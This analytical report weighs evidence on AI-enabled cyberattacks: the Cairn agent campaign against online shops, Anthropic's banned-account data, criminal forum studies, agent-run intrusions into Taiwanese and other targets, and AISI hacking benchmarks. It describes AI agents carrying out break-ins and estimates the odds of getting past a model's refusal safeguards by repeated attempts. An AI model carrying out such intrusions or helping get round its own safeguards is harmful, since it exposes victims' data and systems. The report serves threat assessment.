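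Collecting the money is still hard, and most of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data paid nothing. Attackers have to negotiate with victims who might pay, then convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money without being traced by the police. AI can draft and translate the messages and perhaps do much of the haggling. It can also help recruit money mules, but the mules still risk arrest. More attacks also lead to more complaints from victims and more evidence for investigators, so collecting the money could become harder as other parts of an attack become easier.

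The calculation below shows how much difference a slow stage makes. It uses invented hours for a small gang that does all its own work.

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the victim and writing the bait | 10 | 1 |
| Breaking in and finding valuable data | 30 | 3 |
| Negotiating, collecting and laundering | 40 | 40 |
| Whole attack | 80 | 44 |

AI makes the first two stages ten times as fast, but the gang gets through only 1.8 times as many attacks. If AI sped up only the research and the bait, a whole attack would take 71 hours and the gang would get through only 13% more attacks. Even if the first two stages took no time, the gang could only double its number of attacks. Computer scientists use this principle, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole program.

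Larger criminal operations divide the work among specialists, so the slowest team limits how many attacks the operation can complete. Suppose one team breaks into five companies a week and another has time to extort five. If AI lets the first team break into 50, the second can still extort only five.

The other 45 break-ins still cause harm. The gang can pick the five richest victims out of 50 and sell access to the rest to other criminals. It can also spend some of the extra profit on more negotiators. A bottleneck therefore limits how many victims get a ransom demand more reliably than it limits the total harm, because the average loss may go up. And a company that finds an intruder has to investigate and repair its systems even if the intruder earns nothing.

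### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies left an unusually full record of how little effort the early stages of an attack now take. The hacker used Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates AI agents. The operator gives Cairn a starting point and a goal. The agents then post what they discover to a shared board and decide what to do next, and the operator can add hints. Cairn's author said in a post on X, reported by Reuters, that it was not intended for hacking attacks.

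Criminals who run Cairn often leave its control panel open to anyone who finds the address. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), Snorre Fagerland, a NorForge researcher who watched the attacks, describes more than 20 open panels that were probably run by criminals. The largest cluster had 14 panels and over 1,100 attack projects. Reuters wrote of a single hacker, but Fagerland called the cluster a group, so it is uncertain how many people were behind it.

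The hacker chose targets with some care. A typical task described them as genuine online shops with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, and noted that an automated browser had already confirmed that each would accept an order. This is the filtering Herley wrote about. A quick check removed poor prospects before the agents started on the more demanding work.

The agents began on 25 September and had tried more than 1,200 sites by mid-October, according to Claims Journal. Simple division gives the price of a break-in:

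| | Approximate figure |
|---|---|
| Sites attempted | 1,200 |
| Companies breached | 100 |
| Cost of the AI | $5,000 |
| Cost per attempt ($5,000 ÷ 1,200) | $4 |
| Success rate (100 ÷ 1,200) | 8% |
| Cost per break-in ($5,000 ÷ 100) | $50 |

NorForge's own averages differ slightly. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports them as a cost of about $5 per project, including failed and interrupted ones, and a success rate of about 10%. These also work out to $50 per break-in, but they don't independently confirm that figure because they come from the same panels.

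The AI bill is an estimate, because AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents used. Even if the true bill was three times as high, a break-in would still have cost only $150.

That is very little for the amount of work involved. Successful break-ins took just under 23 hours on average, so a hundred of them took about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. That total excludes the time agents spent on the other 1,100 sites. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, 23 hours of human labour would cost $460. A good hacker might be much faster than the agents, but would have to be about nine times as fast to match $50, even without pay for failed attempts. People who can do this work could probably also earn more than $20 an hour. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters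 that some of the agents' techniques were "not script kiddie stuff", meaning that they were beyond amateurs who run other people's tools.

The $50 in the break-even formula covers only the cost of getting in, not the servers, the hacker's own time or any of the cost of collecting. Fagerland thinks the aim was lasting access to shops and payment systems "for later monetization", so the hacker may have had most of the collecting still to do. If only one break-in in ten makes money, the AI cost per paying victim is $500 rather than $50. That would still be a good investment if a paying victim brought in several thousand dollars, but not if the access sold for $100.

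Some of what the agents collected was probably worthless. Radar Digital reported that the open panels exposed hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets, and that an automated checker classified 11% of them as valid, though it may have been unable to test some of the others.

The success rate has a similar weakness. Criminal groups defined a finished project differently, and this one counted getting into a site as success even if there was nothing to steal. NorForge confirmed some of the break-ins by finding the intruder's access tools on the victims' sites.

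The victims' losses are still unknown, and so is how much data, if any, the hacker took. Cummins, the engine maker, said that the site in its case belonged to an outside vendor and that it was still investigating. Even small losses at each company could add up to far more than the hacker spent. If each of 100 companies spent a hypothetical $10,000 on investigation and repairs, the total would be $1 million, or 200 times the AI bill, even if the hacker earned nothing. If the hacker used the access to copy customers' card details at a few busy shops, the damage could be much larger.

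Fagerland could watch only criminals careless enough to leave their panels open, and more careful ones may be better at making money. Even among the careless, one hacker stole a large amount of credit card data and another tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. In September, the security company Gambit documented a separate series of thefts in which AI agents helped thieves take at least 600,000 card records from 25 companies. Those thieves had got well beyond initial access, but they still had to find buyers for the cards before the banks cancelled them.

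## Are attackers using AI for old methods or new ones?

Attackers mostly use AI for old methods, as far as anyone has been able to see. Researchers have gone through accounts that an AI company banned, criminal forums, the files of firms that investigate break-ins, and chat logs that careless intruders left exposed. Nearly everywhere, they found attackers using AI for familiar things. The main exception concerns who runs an attack, not how attackers get in. In a few cases, an AI agent did most of the work of a team of hackers, and people stepped in only occasionally.

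### What banned attackers wanted from Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shared data with Verizon, covering March 2025 to February 2026, on 793 attackers it had banned. Anthropic sorted their requests to Claude by technique, using the MITRE catalogue. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

To judge how unusual these techniques were, Verizon used MITRE's list of known malicious programs and hacking tools, which records the techniques each one uses. A technique used by dozens of these programs is well established, and Verizon counts a technique as rare if at most one program uses it. Across 9,897 observations, the median technique was used by 55 listed programs, and under 2.5% of observations involved a rare technique. The most common requests were for routine tasks such as disguising files and cleaning up traces. The rare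 ones included tampering with the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads.

Verizon concluded that, for now, AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. It added that this assessment might be out of date by the time anyone read it.

The 2.5% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because attackers without AI also stick mostly to common techniques. If rare techniques made up 1% of what those attackers do, AI would have more than doubled the share, but if they made up 5%, AI users would be the more conventional group. Verizon gives no figure for attackers without AI, so its data can show that AI users mostly use common techniques, but not whether AI has made them more or less likely to do so.

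Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into victims' systems, but in Verizon's breach records it began 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier. AI-written phishing has not visibly displaced other ways in. Phishing could still be growing if other kinds of break-in are growing at the same rate, and the breach records leave out fraud against individuals, where better writing may matter more. Exploiting vulnerabilities made up another 32% of the AI-assisted techniques, and its share of breaches rose sharply. But companies also had more serious flaws to patch that year and took longer to patch them, which could have caused the same rise without AI.

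### A risk score that went up

In June 2026 Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a longer analysis of much the same accounts. It added a twelfth month of data, for a total of 832 accounts. Because the two samples overlap almost completely, the second study can't independently confirm the first, but it gives more detail about what the attackers wanted.

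| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation. Collecting data may be an exception, but the table can't separate attackers who asked Claude to write a data-stealing program in advance from those whose agent was itself stealing files, because both would count in the same row.

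Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things.

The score adds three components: how threatening the attacker seems, how much Claude contributed to the harm they wanted, and the actual or potential impact. The four-factor estimate of expected harm multiplies its components, so an attacker who never attacks anyone adds nothing to it. Under Anthropic's method, someone who writes working malware and never uses it can still get a substantial score. That makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, because it wants to catch malware before anyone uses it. But scores can rise when expected harm does not, and Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict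 whether an attack will succeed.

The jump from 33% to 56% may also overstate the underlying change in scores. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an invented figure, a rise of only about six points in the average would produce the whole jump, because so many accounts lie close to the line between low and medium risk. Hardly any accounts moved above medium risk, and in the data that Verizon received, less than 1% of attackers counted as high or critical risk.

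Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their other evidence for a change in behaviour is modest. Use of Claude to look for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% between the two halves, and use for phishing fell by 8.6%. They call this shift subtle, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16 throughout. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the same work, describes the shift in stronger terms, as attackers applying AI deeper in the attack.

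The least skilled attackers used Claude for about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled for about 20. Guru and colleagues point out that five years ago, a range of 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation. Attackers may not have succeeded at every technique they asked for help with, but investigators can no longer infer much about an attacker from the number of techniques involved.

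### What a list of techniques leaves out

All these attackers used Anthropic's models, got caught, and left enough detail for the company to classify what they did. The sample excludes anyone who ran a freely downloadable model on their own computer or used Claude without being noticed. Those people could well be more inventive than the attackers in the sample, but they could also be less inventive, since a criminal who only wants emails translated gives Anthropic little reason to investigate.

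Another problem is that the catalogue has no entry for an AI that decides what to do next. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 observations to its entries, but an attack that AI ran from start to finish would also appear in the data as a series of familiar techniques.

In November 2025, Anthropic had disclosed a similar attack. A Chinese state-sponsored group had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to open-source penetration-testing tools. The agent scouted targets, broke in, moved through networks and stole data. It chose many of its own steps and needed people only at a few key moments, though people had picked the targets and built the system that linked the tools.

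The campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts with low risk scores used. Anthropic still gave it 100 out of 100, the highest score in the study, because of how the agent linked the techniques together.

The group got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries but failed against most of the dozens of organisations it tried. Guru and colleagues give no figure for what it took. The agent used older tools, which a competent team could have run against the same targets, but with the agent the group didn't need that team. A spy agency with a fixed number of hackers can attack more targets if each hacker supervises several agents, so this is scale-driven risk even though the way of staffing the attack was new.

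### What criminals tell each other

Researchers can study criminal forums without relying on an AI company to catch anyone. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected more than 100 million posts from such forums and chat channels over 15 years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, picked out 97,895 threads related to AI, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

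The researchers found little sign that AI was turning novices into hackers. Forum members who could already program used chatbots to look up commands and track down errors, much as they had used search engines before. Members who couldn't program got more from the ready-made scripts shared on the forums than from chatbots. When one member proudly explained how to hide malware with AI, another replied that an analyst hunting for such malware would be celebrating. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability.

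AI did catch on in businesses that depend on volume, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. These were already heavily automated, and members complained about how much tidying up the output needed. Some romance scammers reported losing victims to chatbots, because lonely people could now talk to an AI companion instead. AI may have slightly reduced the harm from romance scams, which a count of AI-enabled attacks would not show.

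Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026. From January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for programming, though mostly for the ordinary code that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they'd finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it, which fits the earlier point that collecting the money is often the hard part.

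The study covers forums that are open to anyone, so it is weak evidence about closed groups or governments. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI hacking worked well, someone would be selling tools or tutorials for it on the forums, as happened with earlier innovations. This is a good argument, but AI agents weaken it, because a person whose agent finds the flaw and writes the exploit has less reason to ask a forum for help or buy a script there. The researchers themselves interpret falling discussion of AI-written spam articles as a sign that the method had started to work and people no longer needed to talk about it. Silence about AI hacking might sometimes mean the same thing, although the spammers boasted about their results before the discussion fell.

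Security companies that monitor the criminal underground disagree about how much AI has changed it. Group-IB describes AI as "core infrastructure" for criminals and counted 23,621 new threads and 298,231 replies about AI abuse on dark web forums in 2025. Those numbers measure discussion rather than use, and by Group-IB's own account interest peaked in 2023, when chatbots were far less useful for hacking. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) is closer to the Cambridge findings. It found that criminals were using AI to speed up routine tasks and had not taken up fully autonomous hacking the way people had expected.

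### What investigators find after a break-in

Mandiant, a Google-owned company, investigates break-ins for victims, and its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Mandiant blames the vast majority of successful intrusions on basic human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32%. Email phishing, the task AI seems best suited to, fell from 14% to 6%.

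Investigators mostly see the victim's side, where an exploit looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. "Direct result" is also a demanding standard. A company that leaves a serious flaw unpatched has made a basic mistake, but AI may still be the reason an attacker had time to target it. Mandiant's data is therefore good evidence that attackers did not need new methods in 2025, but weaker evidence about how much AI helped them with the old ones.

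The report also suggests that attacks can speed up for reasons other than AI. Criminals who specialise in breaking into companies often pass the access on to another group. The median time before that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks this is because the groups now work together directly instead of selling access on a market.

Google's researchers have found a few programs that are new in a narrow technical sense, because they query a language model while running on the victim's machine. So far this hasn't helped attackers much. The Russian group Fancy Bear built AI into its spying malware LAMEHUG, but the security company CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS.

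### What people still did in the break-ins of 2026

The forum study ended in July 2026, and most of the other data is older. The best evidence of attackers' use of agents in more recent attacks comes from intruders who left their own records unprotected, such as the hacker who used Cairn against online shops.

One attacker was close to the novice whom Hughes and colleagues had trouble finding. The research group OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from a server he had taken over. He typed vague, misspelled instructions such as "recon this" and had the same agent edit his CV, which revealed his full name (BGR, *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*). The agent looked for exposed services, identified likely vulnerabilities, wrote the exploits and gathered the data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker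 used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The attacker chose the targets and kept the agent going.

He got data from at least 14 companies and tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. TechRadar reported that OALABS found no evidence that he made money from the stolen data. The agent's tasks were the ordinary steps of a break-in, so a skilled hacker could probably have managed without AI, though this attacker probably couldn't have. It's still unclear how much harm AI added, because other criminals can also find flaws that an agent can find with so little instruction, and someone else might have broken into some of the 14 companies within the year.

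Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, has studied a larger set of logs, from attackers who used several companies' models. It concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. One novice got a working tool for knocking websites offline but kept running into problems he didn't understand. An experienced bulk mailer with little programming skill had AI build a mailing platform, then spent much of the time getting it to fix faults it had introduced. The most capable attackers assembled series of zero-days to disclose or sell. Attacks using those zero-days would not stand out as new in the MITRE catalogue, because its entries are so broad.

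These findings can be reconciled with the OALABS case. Breaking into a badly defended company has a clear end point, and an agent can keep trying until something works. A criminal business has to keep running for months, which requires someone who can tell when the AI has made a mistake.

A Russian-speaking ransomware gang called Aur0ra fell somewhere in between. The security company Gambit found 28 of the gang's chat sessions with Cursor, a coding assistant, from April and May 2026. The hackers gave short orders such as "Find any working passwords", and the agent offered advice and carried out hundreds of malicious operations. The gang used the agent against at least seven companies, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a German maker of garage doors. For one victim, the agent recommended a well-known hacking tool, so older tools would have been enough for at least part of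 the work.

Reuters, in the report carried by Claims Journal, could not establish how much the agent contributed to the break-ins, or whether the gang stole data in every case. One victim appeared on the gang's leak site, which usually means the victim didn't pay. Eyal Sela of Gambit guessed that the AI made the hackers 30%, 40% or 50% faster. In the earlier invented example of an 80-hour attack, working 40% faster on everything before the ransom demand would let the gang complete about 17% more attacks, a much smaller gain than the phrase "AI hacking spree" suggests.

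AI could also help attackers choose what to steal. Gambit later described three more attackers, including a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in break-ins at six organisations, and found attackers using AI to pick out valuable business information (Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*). This wouldn't show up as a new technique either, but it could raise the loss from each successful attack, since a gang that finds the most damaging files can demand more for them.

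Attackers have given AI agents more freedom against government targets. In the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, one operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to scout hundreds of servers and refine exploits quickly. CSIS stresses that the operator directed every stage and was already capable. In spring 2026, it judged that autonomous attacks were still "largely aspirational". That was a fair description of most cases at the time, but it was soon out of date.

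From 1 to 4 July 2026, AI agents attacked the Taiwanese government in 12 waves, with up to eight working in parallel. They started from one government website, mapped 21 systems connected to it, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) gives these figures from an analysis by Dream Security, which obtained an archive of the operation. The agents chose which systems to explore and when to move on to new targets. People picked Taiwan, set the goals and assembled the software from two open-source projects. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack in August, but only Dream has published a technical analysis of the archive.

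The number of stolen records is small for an attack on a government. The agents also "reached" the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies, though it is again unclear how far they got. They used the old methods of guessing weak passwords, exploiting publicly known flaws and taking advantage of badly configured systems. More ambitiously, they downloaded sample code for the government's login system and searched it for weaknesses, but nothing they found led to a confirmed break-in. Tenable, which sells products for finding such exposures, calls the role of AI "additive, not transformative".

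So a patient team with ordinary tools could have done the same, given enough people. Stronger passwords and properly configured systems would have stopped much of it either way. But without AI, the attackers might not have found enough people, or might not have thought Taiwan's personnel records worth their time.

Even with the same software, an attacker may prefer to steal data and take control of systems by hand. Tenable also describes a Chinese-speaking individual who worked alone and used one of the two open-source projects from the Taiwan attack to scan automatically for vulnerable systems. This person then stole data from three targets and took control of 11 other systems, all manually.

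## What do tests of AI hacking skill say about real harm?

Records of real attacks show only what attackers have already tried. Researchers can look further ahead by testing what AI models can do, and models have improved very quickly at hacking tests. But the skill these tests measure leads to harm only if attackers can get access to it, choose to use it, get past a network's defenders and, in most cases, make money.

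### Puzzles and known flaws

In a capture-the-flag competition, contestants break into deliberately flawed programs and websites and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 40 such puzzles from four competitions. It is saturated, meaning the best models are so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored that close to the maximum.

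The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on its own hacking puzzles. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 50%. Four months later, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

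AISI also estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, partly by timing experts, and uses this to work out the length of task each model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes of expert work. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, including one that would take an expert about 12 hours, so AISI can't use these puzzles to find the model's limit.

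Other tests use vulnerabilities that once existed in real software. CyberGym gives a model descriptions of 1,507 old flaws and tests whether it can use them to crash the programs. Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it, and Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated too. ExploitBench, which is harder, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It gives credit for up to 16 abilities an attacker could gain, the last of which is running any code they like. In June 2026 the leading models' scores still differed widely, but SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by the autumn.

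### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker has to link many steps together, as in a real break-in. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Nobody was watching the network, it had no defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

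AISI tested nine models. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Four others had five runs each with the same limit, and the two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had ten runs each with up to 10 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 had the next highest average, at 16 steps.

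A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished 6 of 10 runs. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial control systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from a much harder network that has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

| Network | Model | Runs that took over the target |
|---|---|---|
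| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. Ten or twelve runs is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview could be luck. The difference on Zero Energy is far too large to be luck.

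*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) presumably refers to an unusually fast run. To get through the range, the models experimented on the hardened services and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

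Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI to respond to an alarm. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and some of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. These conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. But Zero Energy also had no employees to trick and no forgotten old systems, and most real companies have plenty of both.

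The security company Irregular has a similar test, CyScenarioBench, on which models still fall short of the maximum score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview had scored 29% and its successor, Mythos 5, 37%.

### Unknown flaws in real software

The most realistic tests ask a model to find and exploit flaws that nobody knows about, called zero-days. Anthropic's most alarming claim about Mythos Preview was that it could do this. The model could find zero-days and build working exploits for them in every major operating system and browser, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could secure their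 software (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks.

The outside evidence supports the claim about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some of the comparisons that sceptics cited to show it scoring about the same as GPT-5.5 used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and many used benchmarks on which top models already scored close to the maximum.

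It's less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. The startup AISLE showed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program, though, so AISLE's result only partly undercuts Anthropic's claim.

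The partner companies were mostly impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new classes of vulnerability. But the lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, saw no sign that it was better than earlier AI tools. It found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that the earlier tools were already very good. It could also mean that curl had too few flaws left for any model to look impressive.

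Irregular has since tested newer models with FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for AI. The zero in the last row therefore offers little reassurance.

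GPT-6 Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used database system that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also exploited a browser flaw, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. In OpenAI's own tests, according to SecurityWeek, the model broke out of a browser sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system by combining several flaws. Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, but the two companies probably mean different things by "hardened".

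### People with and without AI help

A model's score when it works alone doesn't show how much it would help a person. Human uplift studies test this by comparing people with and without AI, although they measure success at tasks and not harm. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had 62 people attempt hacking challenges, first with only a search engine and then with Meta's Llama 3. AI made no statistically significant difference to how many they completed, but success varied so much from person to person that the study could have detected only a large effect.

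The research organisation RAND ran a bigger trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly split 157 people into two groups and gave one group access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone then attempted attacks from start to finish. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical people.

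AI may have had an effect in the trial even though most of the measured effects were not statistically significant. For example, if each group had 40 novices and about 30% of them finished (both figures are invented), chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the groups. The models also refused some questions from half of the people who had access to them, which slowed those people down. Refusals would not slow criminals who use a model without safeguards.

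A month after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude Code, running models from early 2026, on the same challenges. Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The people in the trial had been given eight hours. The follow-up used newer models and replaced the chatbots with an agent, so it can't show which change mattered more. It also had no control group, but this hardly matters for the harder challenges, because almost nobody had solved them before.

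Experienced hackers may gain more from AI than novices do. In a competition run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways.

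Other sceptical findings have become just as outdated. In 2024 Wan and colleagues reported that Llama 3, acting alone in a simulated ransomware attack, could not exploit its target effectively or keep its access to the network. That was a fair assessment of Llama 3, but anyone who still relied on it in 2026 would have badly underestimated that year's models.

### Scores that are too high or too low

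Tests overstate the danger when they spare the model work that a real attacker must do. CyberGym, for example, describes each flaw to the model. This is fairly realistic for recently patched flaws, because software makers often describe them publicly, but an attacker looking for a zero-day gets no description. Test designers also tend to pick targets they know someone can break, while real attackers waste effort on targets with no usable flaw.

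Real attackers, though, have the advantage of choosing their victims. The hacker who tried 1,200 websites needed to break into only one in twelve. A model that fails against most targets can still do a lot of damage if it is cheap enough to try on all of them.

Poor tools can make a model look weaker than it is. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a competition held that year in which outside teams entered their own AI agents. The results far exceeded the organisers' expectations, with four of the seven agents solving 19 of the 20 challenges. In another contest with 62 challenges, one agent solved 20 and another only 5.

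Small budgets have a similar effect. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates the length of task that models can complete, and it says this limit understates what they can do. At the cost per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, that many tokens would cost less than $6. A spy agency would spend far more on a valuable target, but the website hacker spent about $4 per attempt, so the limit is not unreasonably low for mass attacks.

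Outsiders can also test only the models that companies give them. AISI measured twice the success rate on The Last Ones after it received a newer version of Mythos Preview, though with so few runs the true improvement is uncertain. Its Zero Energy report gives results only for OpenAI's models, and AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

### From a score to a loss

Attackers need access to a capable model to benefit from this skill, and OpenAI's safeguards are a real obstacle. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. An attacker's real chances could be much lower, because a full attack needs many answers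 and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely.

Attackers can avoid these safeguards by running open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025 those models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and AISI found that the gap later narrowed. If the 2025 gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

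There is good evidence that attackers are using the AI models they can get. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers. This does not show that the total number of attacks rose. Earlier in November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). So those who doubted what AI could do were wrong, but those who doubted that better models would immediately cause a wave of damage have been more accurate so far.

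The evidence is much weaker on whether AI can get past live defenders. AISI's ranges had none. In Irregular's separate tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%, even though Astra was far better at almost everything else. The models tested in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) could alter malicious code to get past security software on a machine, but that is only one part of hiding from a security team. The NCSC says that the AI hacking tools now in use are easy to detect, though future ones may not be. A 15-hour attack also gives defenders time to respond if they are monitoring their systems.

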